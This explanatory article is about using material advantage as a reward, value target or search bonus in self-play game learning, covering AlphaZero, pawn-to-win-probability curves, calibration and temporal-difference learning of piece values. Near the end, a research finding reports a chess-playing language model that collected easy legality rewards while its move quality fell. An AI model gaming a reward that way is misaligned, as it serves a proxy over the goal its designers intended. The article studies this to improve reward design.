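# Material advantage as an intermediate reward in self-play board-game learning

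## Game results, material and self-play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It has produced board-game programs that start from random moves, play only against themselves and become stronger than any human. Most of these programs receive one reward per game, for the final result. Designers have often wanted to give some reward earlier, and in chess the usual candidate is material, meaning the pieces a side still has on the board. Winning a pawn normally improves a program's position, and the gain can be measured immediately, while the result may be forty moves away. But a program rewarded for winning pawns may learn to pursue them even when that makes it less likely to win the game.

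### Rewards, policies and value functions

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, give the natural rewards for chess as +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. This scheme is the result reward. The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

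Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a win counts the same however late it comes. With γ = 0.99, a win that arrives 80 moves from now counts for 0.99⁷⁹, or about 0.45, while a reward for a capture on the next move counts in full. Discounting therefore favours early rewards over late ones, which matters whenever a designer rewards both captures and wins.

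The program chooses its moves using a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move in each position. A value function gives the expected return from each position under a particular policy. With the result reward and no discounting, the expected return is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Adding one and dividing by two gives the expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw.

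In a two-player game, the value of a position also depends on the opponent. A position worth 0.9 against a beginner may be worth nothing against a master. In self-play, the opponent is the program itself or one of its earlier versions, so it improves along with the learner, and the values the learner is trying to estimate keep changing.

### The AlphaZero training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and outputs p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, a number that estimates the game's result. The network's parameters, θ, start at random values. Training then repeats four steps.

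1. The program searches. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play down a tree of possible continuations, preferring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to high values of v, and that few earlier simulations have tried. The number of visits to each move gives a new list of move probabilities, π.
2. It plays a move drawn from π, for White and Black alike. Some random noise in the search gives unexpected moves a chance.
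3. It records the result. When the game ends, the rules determine z: +1, 0 or −1. The program stores the positions of the game, each with its π and with z as seen by the side to move.
4. It updates the network, changing θ a little at a time to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference (z − v)² moves the network's estimate v toward the actual result z. The middle term moves p toward the probabilities the search produced, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

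The updated network then guides the next round of searches. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to match π tends to improve its play, while training v to predict z ties v to real outcomes. AlphaZero always plays with its latest network. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with the best network so far and replaced it only when a newer one won more than 55% of the games between them.

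For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. It then beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Its training assigns no point values to the pieces. The network receives the location of every piece, so the information in a material count is available to it, but its value estimate v comes to reflect that information only as far as it helps predict the game result z.

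### Credit assignment

When the final result is the only reward, all of the winner's moves are labelled +1 and all of the loser's −1, even though the winner will have made some poor moves and the loser some good ones. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, with about 30 legal moves in each position. Working out which of these many decisions led to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

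In principle, a learner can identify the better moves by averaging results over many games, but this is slow. Suppose that one move in a position leads to a win 52% of the time and another 50% of the time, with no draws. To separate the two by two standard errors, a learner needs about 5,000 games with each move. A neural network needs fewer because it applies what it learns from one position to similar ones, but the figure illustrates how weakly the final result reflects a single move.

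Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, ran into this limit when building KataGo, a Go program modeled on AlphaZero. The search gives the policy output a new target at every recorded move, but the value output gets "only one noisy binary result per entire game". KataGo's main run produced 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, so on average about 57 positions shared each result. Wu gives the example of a game lost mainly through misjudging one region of the board. The network can't locate that mistake from the result alone and needs many more games to learn where it was.

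In some games an untrained program almost never wins, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread armies over a grid, see only the cells next to their own, and win by capturing the opponent's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) found that a random policy rarely reaches a general that starts at least 17 steps away. They therefore began training with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages, moving on each time the program won at least 60% of 512 test games against a player making random moves.

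With that curriculum and a reward only for winning or losing, their program learned to beat the two strongest human players, although its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. Long games and late rewards therefore make learning take more computation but do not prevent it, and the main reason to add an earlier reward is to reduce that computation.

### Counting material

Chess players already use a signal that is available before the game ends, material advantage, which is the total value of one side's pieces minus the other's. By convention a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. If White has a queen, a rook and five pawns (19) and Black has two rooks, a bishop and five pawns (18), White is ahead by 1 point, the value of a pawn.

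These values are not part of the rules of chess. Shannon, who used them in his proposed evaluation formula, took them from the experience of many games and credited them with only "a kind of statistical validity". The side with the larger total has the better position, other things being equal, a condition he emphasized. Players still count material because more pieces can attack and defend more squares, and an extra pawn may reach the far end of the board and become a queen. The count also helps them judge exchanges, since giving up a rook for a knight loses material worth about two pawns. It is also much quicker to work out than the true value of a position. Shannon observed that a player who is a queen ahead may have an easy win, while a player who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. Records of past games allow a rough conversion of such leads into win probabilities.

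The material count is reliable only in a quiet position, where no capture is about to change it. When White takes a queen and Black is about to take back, White is nine pawns ahead for only one move. According to Silver and colleagues, conventional engines such as Stockfish handle this by searching through the pending captures and checks before they evaluate a position. A learner that used the count immediately after the first capture would be training on a value that is wrong by a queen.

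Other games have their own versions of material, and its link to winning differs between them. In Go, each side scores the points it occupies or surrounds at the end, the second player gets a fixed compensation, and the higher total wins. In chess, the final material count does not determine the winner, since a player who is a queen ahead can still be checkmated. In Generals.io, material consists of army, land and castles. Land and castles produce more army, so a lead tends to grow. But taking a castle uses up 40 to 50 army units, so even a sound capture lowers the army count at first and leaves the player weaker for a while.

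### Sutton and Barto's warning

A reward for captures is a proxy reward, because capturing pieces usually goes with winning but is not the same as winning. It is also a shaping reward if designers give it during the game to speed up learning. Sutton and Barto advise against such rewards in section 3.2 of their textbook, writing that a chess-playing agent should be "rewarded only for actually winning", and not for subgoals such as taking pieces or gaining control of the centre. An agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to reach them without winning, for example by taking the opponent's pieces "even at the cost of losing the game".

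The argument rests on the definition of the return, because the learner maximises a sum in which rewards for winning, the actual goal, and rewards for material, which are only hints, are added together with no distinction. Shannon faced the same question of how to weigh material against winning in 1950. His formula gives the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms could total, so that no gain in material outweighs checkmate.

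Sutton and Barto describe the possibility that a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to pursue them at the expense of winning. They report no experiment and do not estimate how large the reward would have to be for this to happen. Their objection applies less to potential-based shaping rewards, which provably leave the best play unchanged. They do not object to using a designer's knowledge of what pieces are worth, but in a footnote they recommend building it into the learner's initial policy or value function instead of the reward.

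### Four places where material can enter

Material, or the score in a game like Go, can enter a learner at four places:

1. as a reward, paid during the game and added into the return;
2. as the training target of the value function, replacing the result or mixed with it;
3. as an adjustment to search, added when the program compares moves;
4. as an extra quantity that the network must predict.

Rewarding captures changes the objective, so the policy with the largest return may differ from the one that wins most often. An earlier program for Generals.io, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025), used material in a potential-based shaping reward. It compared the two sides' land, army and castles, using for each the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's count to the enemy's.

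AlphaZero's loss trains v to match the game result z, but a designer can replace z with a number computed from the pieces. The network then learns to forecast material, and the search favors moves with a high material forecast. Using the current material count as the target differs from rewarding captures, because a return counts only future rewards. If a player is already a queen ahead and neither side will capture again, the expected return from capture rewards is zero, while the material target is +9.

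Sutton and Barto's recommendation is milder than either, because it uses material only to set the initial value function, which later results can correct. KnightCap, a chess program that Silver and colleagues list among AlphaZero's forerunners, started with hand-set piece values and reached master level after training against a strong computer opponent.

A program can add a bonus for material or score when its search compares moves, while the network still learns its value v from game results. KataGo's search maximises the utility of winning plus a smaller utility for the margin in points, which Wu included to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. In a match, the bonus affects only the choice of move. During self-play it also affects training, because the search probabilities π are the policy's training target and the chosen moves determine which positions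 and results the network learns from next.

An extra prediction adds terms to the loss but does not directly affect the choice of moves. KataGo's network is trained to predict the final score and the final owner of every point on the board, as well as the winner. If it misjudges one corner, the ownership error is concentrated there, so training targets that mistake. This makes credit assignment easier without rewarding the program for territory. A chess network could similarly predict the material balance twenty moves ahead, which would affect its play only through the layers this prediction shares with p and v. The same quantity can also be used in two of the places at once. KataGo learns to predict the score as an extra training target, and its search uses that prediction to compute the bonus for points.

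## Turning a pawn advantage into a chance of winning

A designer who rewards a program for material as well as for winning has to decide how much a pawn is worth relative to a win. If a win gives a reward of 1 and each captured pawn gives 0.2, capturing five pawns earns as much reward as winning. The designer can get a better figure from records of finished games by collecting positions in which one side was a pawn ahead, checking how those games ended, and repeating this for larger leads. The results usually follow an S-shaped curve, steep around equality and flat at both ends.

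### The logistic curve

Let P be one side's lead in pawns and W its expected score. An extra pawn should matter most when the game is open and hardly at all when it is already decided. The simplest equation with that property is

dW/dP = c · W(1 − W)

where c is a positive constant. The product W(1 − W) reaches its maximum of ¼ at W = ½ and shrinks to zero as W approaches 0 or 1. Moving everything that contains W to the left gives

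dW / (W(1 − W)) = c dP

and integrating both sides gives

ln(W / (1 − W)) = cP + C

With level material neither side has an advantage, so W = ½ at P = 0. The left side is then ln 1 = 0, which makes C zero as well. Writing c as ln(10)/K turns the natural logarithm into a power of ten:

W / (1 − W) = 10^(P/K), and therefore W = 1 / (1 + 10^(−P/K))

W/(1 − W) is the odds in the leader's favour, and a lead of K pawns makes those odds ten to one. K is the only number that has to be estimated from data.

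In chess, W has to be the expected score, although many writers call it the probability of winning. The curve gives each side 50% at level material, and two players cannot both win half their games if some are drawn.

### Fischer and Kannan's fit

The Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo* describes how Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan estimated K in December 2007 from 405,460 computer games. Whenever exactly five plies (single moves by either player) had passed without a capture, they added the game's result to a table entry for the pieces then on the board. The wait screened out most positions in the middle of an exchange. They entered each result twice, once for each colour, on the assumption that material is worth the same to White and Black. They then converted every combination of pieces into a lead in pawns, counting a knight as 4, a bishop as 4.1, a rook as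 6 and a queen as 12. These values are higher than the conventional ones. Fischer and Kannan assumed the logistic form and settled on K = 4, which gives these figures:

| Lead in pawns | Expected score | Gain from the last pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 64.0% | 14.0 points |
| 2 | 76.0% | 12.0 points |
| 3 | 84.9% | 8.9 points |
| 4 | 90.9% | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 94.7% | 3.8 points |
| 6 | 96.9% | 2.3 points |

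The first pawn of advantage adds about six times as much to the expected score as the sixth. A fixed reward per pawn therefore over-rewards a side that is already winning. If a designer sets the reward at 0.14 per pawn, the amount the first pawn adds, a program that gets six pawns ahead receives 0.84, although its expected score has risen by only 0.47.

A reward linear in pawns can favour a different move from a reward based on expected score. A program might have to choose between a safe two-pawn lead and a gamble with an even chance of ending up five pawns ahead or level. The gamble averages 2.5 pawns, so the linear reward favours it, but its expected score is about 72%, against 76% for the safe line.

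The same curve links material to Elo ratings, which measure chess players' strength. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Setting this equal to the material curve gives D = 400P/K, or 100P when K = 4. Being a pawn ahead against an equally rated opponent is therefore worth about as much as being rated 100 points higher with level material.

About four years later, Hair repeated the study in a TalkChess forum post, *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, using 343,789 games between engines rated above 2700 and within 50 points of each other. Hair skipped the first 24 plies, counted only leads that lasted at least six plies, and corrected for White's first-move advantage. A two-pawn lead scored 77.3%, close to the 76.0% on the curve, and K = 4 fitted all the data with an adjusted R² of 0.9983. But Hair used the conventional piece values,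 which count an extra knight as 3 pawns, so the predicted score is 85%. With Fischer and Kannan's value of 4, it is 91%. Hair could not explain why two different sets of values gave the same K.

Replying to Hair, the programmer H. G. Muller reported a larger effect in games where one side started without a pawn, with the other side scoring about 68%. Muller suggested that engines rarely give up a pawn for nothing, so the side a pawn down in an ordinary game often has something in return, such as more active pieces. Hair thought this likely. The K = 4 curve describes leads that arise in play, so it may understate the value of an extra pawn when the opponent has nothing in return.

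### The Lichess and Stockfish conversions

Current chess software mostly converts an engine's evaluation, rather than a bare material count, into a chance of winning. An evaluation is an overall score for a position, calculated by searching ahead, that reflects king safety, mobility and many other factors as well as material. It is usually measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with 100 centipawns displayed as +1.00. A position with level material can therefore have an evaluation of +1.00.

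The chess website Lichess converts Stockfish's evaluation with a formula that simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Lichess converts evaluations to winning chances with the same logistic curve, setting K at about 6.25. This gives 59% at +1.00 and 75% at +3.00, and makes a pawn worth about 64 Elo points. Lichess based the curve on games between players rated 2300 on its site. It adopted the conversion because losing 300 centipawns is a serious blunder in a level position but nearly irrelevant in a decided one. On its curve, a fall from 0.00 to −3.00 lowers the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, while a fall from +9.00 to +6.00 lowers it by about 6.

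That curve is too flat for grandmasters. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, analysed about 4,500 recent games and kept those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the ratings were less than 50 points apart. The best logistic fit gives an expected score of 68% at +1.00, and its constant, 0.007545, is about twice the one Lichess uses. Even this curve overestimated the grandmasters' scores from +3.00 upward. A curve based on the arctangent, which approaches 100% more slowly, came closer.

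Stockfish no longer ties its unit to a pawn. Its developers define +1.00 as the evaluation at which the engine has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, with 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds a move. Most of the other games end in draws, so the expected score at +1.00 is about 75%. The model behind the definition uses separate curves for wins and losses:

win = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − a)/b))

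loss = 1 / (1 + exp((v + a)/b))

Here v is the engine's internal evaluation, a is the value at which it wins half its games, and b sets how gradually the chance of winning changes around that point. Draws make up the remainder. a and b depend on how much material is left.

The developers refitted the model on 1 September 2026, using 109 million positions from about 2 million games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces their log. When 58 of the original 78 points of material remain on the board, a is 304 and b is about 61, or 0.199 on a scale where a equals one pawn. With these values, the model predicts a 98.7% chance of a draw when the evaluation is level. At +0.50 it predicts a 7.5% chance of a win and an expected score of 54%, and at +1.50 it predicts a 92% chance of a win and an expected score of 96%.

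The largest gains come from the second and third half-pawns, which each add about 21 percentage points to the expected score, compared with about 4 for the first. Engines this strong can usually draw a slightly worse position, so an advantage adds little until it is nearly large enough to win. Between such players, a reward based on the K = 4 curve would be too large for the first half-pawn and too small for the second.

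The table compares expected scores on the four curves. The first column is a material lead for the K = 4 curve and an engine evaluation for the other three.

| Pawns | K = 4 | Lichess | Grandmasters, logistic fit | Stockfish, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 55% | 59% | 54% |
| 1 | 64% | 59% | 68% | 75% |
| 2 | 76% | 68% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 85% | 75% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 98% | over 99.9% |

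### Why the curves differ

Part of the difference comes from the players' strength. In *Sliding-Scale Problems*, Regan (2018) used positions from games in which both players were rated within 10 points of 2000. An evaluation of +1.00 corresponded to an expected score of about 70%, the same as a 150-point rating advantage. The curve relating evaluation to expected score is steeper for stronger players, so an extra pawn that matters little to a beginner may decide the game for a world champion. Regan concludes that much of chess skill is turning an advantage into points.

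Hair found the opposite among engines. When the sample included weaker programs playing faster games, the best-fitting curve became steeper, with K at about 3.5. Hair noted that weaker engines also draw less often. Stronger players seem both to convert leads more reliably and to save more bad positions. Which effect is larger depends on the group of players.

Draws also allow positions with the same expected score to have different chances of winning. A score of 64% can mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws. A player who needs a win to take a tournament would much prefer the first.

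An extra pawn also tends to be worth more later in the game. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, estimated its value in rating points from about three million Lichess positions. Pav adjusted for the difference between the players' ratings, because the stronger player is more likely both to win a pawn and to win the game. The average was 68 points. For an ordinary pawn, excluding the bonus for one that no enemy pawn can stop, the estimate rose from 23 points at plies 10 to 19 to 92 at plies 90 to 99. Between equal players, those figures correspond to expected scores of 53% and 63%. Pav attributes the rise to a lead counting for more when fewer pieces remain, and to late positions more often being quiet. Leaving out less quiet positions, those where the next move was a capture, raised the average value of a pawn from 60 points to 68.

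Estimates also disagree because engines score positions on different scales. Regan (2016), in *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder*, ran two engines, Stockfish 7 and Komodo 10, on the same positions. Komodo's curve was about 5% steeper than Stockfish's for players rated 2000, but flatter for players rated 1750. Across all ratings, the ratio of the two slopes varied between 0.96 and 1.06. Regan had hoped to convert one engine's evaluations into the other's with a fixed multiplier, but concluded that each engine and version would need its own fit.

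A single engine's scale also changes over time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) reports that Stockfish's developers raised the constant a from 377 to 385 in January 2026. They cut it to 304 in September. After the second change, a position previously displayed at about +0.78 appeared as +1.00. An old +3.00 became roughly +3.85, so the Lichess formula gives 80% instead of 75%. The update changed only the displayed numbers, not the engine's play. A designer who builds a reward from displayed centipawns needs to record which engine version produced them.

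Engines do not have to follow a logistic curve. Amir Ban, a chess programmer, argued in 2012 that an evaluation has to fit one to predict results well, and that better prediction makes the engine stronger. Regan answers that programs are "not constrained by the law". An engine can stretch or squeeze its reported values and still play the same moves, as long as the order of the moves stays the same. A reader of Regan's 2016 post added that some programmers tune their evaluations against a logistic curve. If so, the close fits partly reflect how people build engines.

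Reshaping the values without changing their order is harmless only when the program picks the highest number from a list. A learner maximises an average over uncertain outcomes, which depends on the spacing between values as well as their order. In the earlier choice between a safe two-pawn lead and a gamble, positions rank in the same order by pawns as by expected score, but maximising the average of each leads to a different decision.

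### Testing calibration

A conversion is well calibrated if the positions it rates at 70% yield 70% of the points. To test this, a researcher takes games not used to fit the curve, predicts the score from each position, and groups the positions into bins by predicted score. The calibration error is the average absolute difference between each bin's average prediction and average score, weighted by the number of positions in the bin.

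Regan used similar bins to fit a curve. He sorted positions by evaluation in steps of one centipawn, merged neighbouring steps that held fewer than 100 positions, and plotted the average score of each group. The fitted curve had an extra constant, A, for results that no evaluation rules out:

expected score = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + exp(−Bv))

Here v is the evaluation in pawns and B sets the steepness. For players rated 2000, A was about 0.025, so even a player in a hopeless position scored about 2.5% on average. This is because opponents sometimes fail to win from winning positions. A plain logistic curve would approach zero in such positions.

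The fit had an R² above 0.9999999, but University at Buffalo's *Value and Points Expectation* (2025), a set of course notes, points out that it treats positions from the same game as independent even though they share one result. If 100 positions come from 100 decisive games and the true score is 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. If they come from five games with 20 positions each, it is about 20 points. Stockfish's September sample averages 53 positions per game, so its 109 million positions carry much less information than the same number of independent positions would. A sound test resamples whole games to compute error bars and keeps all positions from one game on the same side of the split between fitting and testing.

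A curve can pass this test and still be wrong for a class of positions. Suppose a bin has a predicted score of 64%. If 60% of its positions score 70% and the other 40% score 55%, the average is exactly 64%, and the bin looks perfect. Hair's data contain a real case, in which pawn leads between moves 13 and 25 scored only 55.4%, far below the average for all one-pawn leads. Hair's explanation was that the engines' opening books often give up a pawn for a positional advantage. The K = 4 curve predicts that such a lead adds 14 percentage points to the score, but these leads added only about 5.

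To catch such errors, a researcher has to repeat the test within groups, for example by stage of the game, material left or strength of the players. Stockfish's *WDL model*, the guide to the developers' fitting tool, describes a table that groups results this way, counting every combination of result, move number, material and evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* records that the developers also dropped positions with fewer than 17 points of material, because including them made the fit worse for fuller boards. The resulting curve is more accurate for the positions it covers but unreliable for the barest endgames. No set of groups can cover every kind of position, and a learner that starts to seek out overvalued positions will make the error larger than the one measured in old games.

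### Engine-graded rewards for language models

In 2025 and 2026 several groups used reinforcement learning to train language models to choose chess moves, and they also had to turn evaluations into rewards. The model receives a position as text, usually writes out some reasoning, and names a move. Each move is rewarded immediately, based on a score derived from an engine, so there is no credit assignment problem between moves. Because the models do not learn by self-play, the experiments cannot show how a material reward affects a program that plays whole games against itself, but they can show how the spacing of reward values affects learning.

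Most of these groups used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers the same position several times, and each answer i receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that position. The division also cancels much of the flattening caused by a win-probability curve. If half the answers earn 0.99 and half earn 0.97, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for 0.75 and 0.25. The advantages preserve only the relative spacing of the moves within one position.

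*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. One gave 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The other was the win probability after the move, estimated by a neural network trained on 15 billion moves annotated by Stockfish. The best-move reward failed completely for two of the three models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, and the win-probability reward generally did better. This fits how GRPO works, since a weak model that never finds the best move gets only zeros, while graded rewards still distinguish bad moves from worse ones. *ChessArena* (2025) used a reward between these two, giving credit for any move on a list of Stockfish's top choices, with separate rewards for a legal move and a correctly formatted answer.

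All of Hwang and colleagues' models levelled off at solving 25–30% of puzzles, while human experts solve 60–80%. Fine-tuning two of the models first on 1,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning did not raise this limit. None of the models could reliably work out the position after a few given moves, and the researchers concluded that the models knew too little chess for reinforcement learning to build on.

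*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passed that ceiling using the same win-probability network with newer models and 50,000 training puzzles. After fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning raised the share of best moves from about 21% to 53–54%. Without that fine-tuning, the models still reached 51% and 54%, so the examples do not explain most of the improvement over the 2025 results.

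Training also made the models' own estimates of the position less accurate. In their written reasoning, the models stated a win rate for each candidate move, which Kim and colleagues compared with Stockfish's evaluation, converted to a win rate by the Lichess formula. The average error rose from 31 to 45 percentage points in one model and from 35 to 73 in the other. The second model chose the move it had rated highest only 31% of the time, down from 98%. The reward depended only on the chosen move, so the models were not penalized for stating inaccurate win rates. When the researchers also rewarded accurate win rates, the errors fell to 22 and 29 points, and the models found the best move as often as before. A model can therefore learn good moves from a win-probability reward without learning to estimate win probabilities.

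Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, compared three ways of turning Stockfish's output into a reward:

- expected score;
- win rate, the win probability alone;
- rank, which pays 1 for the best move, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced amounts in between.

Expected score produced the best learning curve on 10,000 held-out puzzles, and the group used it for its later experiments. Stockfish derives win and draw probabilities from the same evaluation, so all three rewards usually put the moves in the same order. The difference in learning most likely comes from how far apart each reward places the moves. For three moves that lead to evaluations of 0.00, −0.50 and −1.00, Stockfish's September 2026 model gives expected scores of 50%, 46% and 25%. Their win rates are all below 1%, and the last two are nearly identical, although the second move usually holds a draw and the third loses half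 the time. Rank gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which makes the two gaps equal even though the first is much smaller in expected score.

In some runs, Zhang and colleagues took the training positions from games against an engine, with Stockfish still grading every move. Models trained this way lost fewer centipawns per move in complete games than models trained on a fixed set of positions, but they solved fewer puzzles.

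Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, stayed with centipawns and let the reward decay exponentially:

reward = exp(−centipawns lost / 120)

The loss is the best move's evaluation minus that of the move played. A perfect move earns a reward of 1, a loss of 50 centipawns earns 0.66, and a loss of 300 earns 0.08. Unlike a reward based on win probability, this one is the same for losing 300 centipawns in a level position as in one already won. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate earns −1.

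Training on this reward raised the share of legal moves from 38% to 52% for a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning. A version that did part of its reasoning without words reached 61%. Both matched Stockfish's first choice only 9–10% of the time, no better than before reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar did not test another decay rate or a win-probability reward on the same model, so the failure to improve on this measure cannot be attributed to the reward's exponential form.

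An earlier version of the reward added points for legality to points for quality. The model learned to collect the legality points, which were easier to earn, and its moves became worse than they had been before reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar then made legality a condition for any positive reward, so that legality and quality were no longer competing sources of reward.

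## Learning what pieces are worth from game results

Fischer and Kannan counted a knight as 4 pawns, and Hair counted it as 3. Their curve fitted both sets of values with K = 4, so it couldn't be used to choose between them. A designer can avoid choosing piece values by keeping the game result as the only reward and letting the program adjust its own values until they predict that result. A queen then ends up worth more than a rook only if an extra queen goes with winning more often than an extra rook does.

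### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes an early step toward this method, though the program left material out of its learning. It scored positions with a weighted sum of 16 features, chosen from a list of 38. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it now obtained by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour.

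Samuel calculated the piece advantage separately, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces, and learning never changed this term. Without this fixed term, the formula could have become perfectly consistent but unrelated to winning, because it produced both scores in the comparison. Samuel gave the example of a program that counts the squares on the board, a number that never changes.

The piece count also defined the program's goal. Samuel noted that reversing the sign of this term makes the program play "give-away" checkers, and that learning can then only make it better at giving pieces away. With the correct sign, the program approached the level of "a better-than-average player" after 28 practice games. It usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead, but it had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. The piece count gives little guidance there, because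 the lead stays the same until the end.

### The temporal-difference update

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, ties the predictions to the game result. The learner moves each prediction toward the next one, and the last prediction toward the actual result. Smith (1999), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, applied it to a weighted material count. For each type of piece i, let cᵢ be the learner's number of such pieces minus the opponent's, and let wᵢ be the value to be learned. Then

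v = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ and P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

P is the predicted expected score. The second formula is the logistic curve again, and programmers call it a squashing function because it compresses any material count into the range from 0 to 1. At the end of a game, the learner changes each piece value by

Δwᵢ = α Σₜ (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)cᵢ,ₖ

Here cᵢ,ₖ is the piece difference in position k. At the last position, the actual result (1, ½ or 0) replaces the next prediction. The learning rate α scales the changes. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a change from one prediction to the next is used to correct predictions made several moves earlier. The factor Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)cᵢ,ₖ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to wᵢ, so a piece value changes most where it affects the prediction most.

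Suppose every piece starts with a value of 1, α is 0.05 and λ is 0.95, as in Smith's main chess experiments. Near the end of a game, the learner has a queen against a rook, and everything else is equal. The count v is 1 − 1 = 0, so P = 0.5. By its next turn, the learner has won a pawn, which makes v = 1 and P = 0.731. It then wins the game.

1. The first error is 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231. It raises the queen's value by 0.05 × 0.231 × 0.25 = 0.0029 and lowers the rook's by the same amount, because the opponent has the rook.
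2. The second error is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. The derivative is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 in the second position and 0.25 in the first, which counts at 95% strength. The queen gains 0.05 × 0.269 × (0.197 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 0.0058, the rook loses as much, and the pawn gains 0.05 × 0.269 × 0.197 = 0.0026.

The queen is now worth 1.0087, the rook 0.9913 and the pawn 1.0026. If the learner had lost from the second position, the second error would have been −0.731, and the queen would have ended at 0.987 and the pawn at 0.993. Winning the pawn raised the prediction, but the loss would have more than cancelled the effect. Over a whole game, the errors add up to the result minus the first prediction, whatever happens in between. By contrast, a bonus for capturing the pawn would have stayed in the return even after a loss.

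The squashing function also limits what the program learns from one-sided positions. A position with P = 0.99 changes the piece values about 1/25 as much as an even one, because the update includes the factor P(1 − P).

Chess programs usually search several plies ahead, and the resulting score is that of the position at the end of the line they consider best for both sides. The update therefore has to use the piece counts in that final position, not the current one. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, named this method TDLeaf. In Smith's program the search also followed captures to their end, so the learner trained mostly on quiet positions.

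### Beal and Smith's self-play experiments

Beal and Smith (1997) used this method to learn chess piece values that did at least as well as the textbook ones. According to Baxter and colleagues, the values became sensible after about 2,000 games of self-play. Don Beal said in a 1998 online discussion, reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*, that the ranking of the pieces by value emerges after around 500 games.

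Smith's thesis gives the fullest account. The program searched four plies ahead and evaluated positions by material alone. It chose at random among equally good moves, so that it would not keep repeating the same game. In five runs of 10,000 games, with all pieces starting at 1, it arrived at these values in pawns:

- knight: 2.6 to 3.0
- bishop: 3.1 to 3.6
- rook: 4.6 to 5.3
- queen: 11.0 to 12.8

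Smith then played each set of learned values against the conventional 3, 3, 5 and 9 in a match of 2,000 games. The learned sets scored 58% or 59% every time, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Some games were still unfinished after 200 moves a side, and Smith awarded these to whichever player both programs evaluated as ahead on material, so the match scores partly measure material.

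The learned pawn values agree closely with Fischer and Kannan's K = 4 curve. Before Smith rescaled them, they ranged from 0.53 to 0.60 across runs. The squashing function turns these numbers into expected scores of 63% to 65%, which correspond to K between 3.8 and 4.3. The K = 4 curve gives 64%. The agreement is striking because Smith's program started with no information about the pieces beyond the rules and played much more weakly than a full chess engine.

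The values still depended on how the program played, and no single value for a queen is correct for every program. The queen was worth 8.1 pawns with a five-ply search and an average of 11.5 with a four-ply search. Smith attributed such differences to a known bias in fixed-depth search, which can favour or penalise the side to move depending on whether the depth is odd or even. Both sets of values beat the conventional ones in matches at their own search depth, scoring 63% and 59%.

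When Smith's program chose its moves at random, it learned nothing useful in 10,000 games. When it searched one ply without following captures, it learned slowly and erratically. Smith's explanation was that a player this weak cannot reliably turn an advantage into a win. A material advantage predicts the result only when the players are good enough to use it, which is a problem for any learner that starts from random play.

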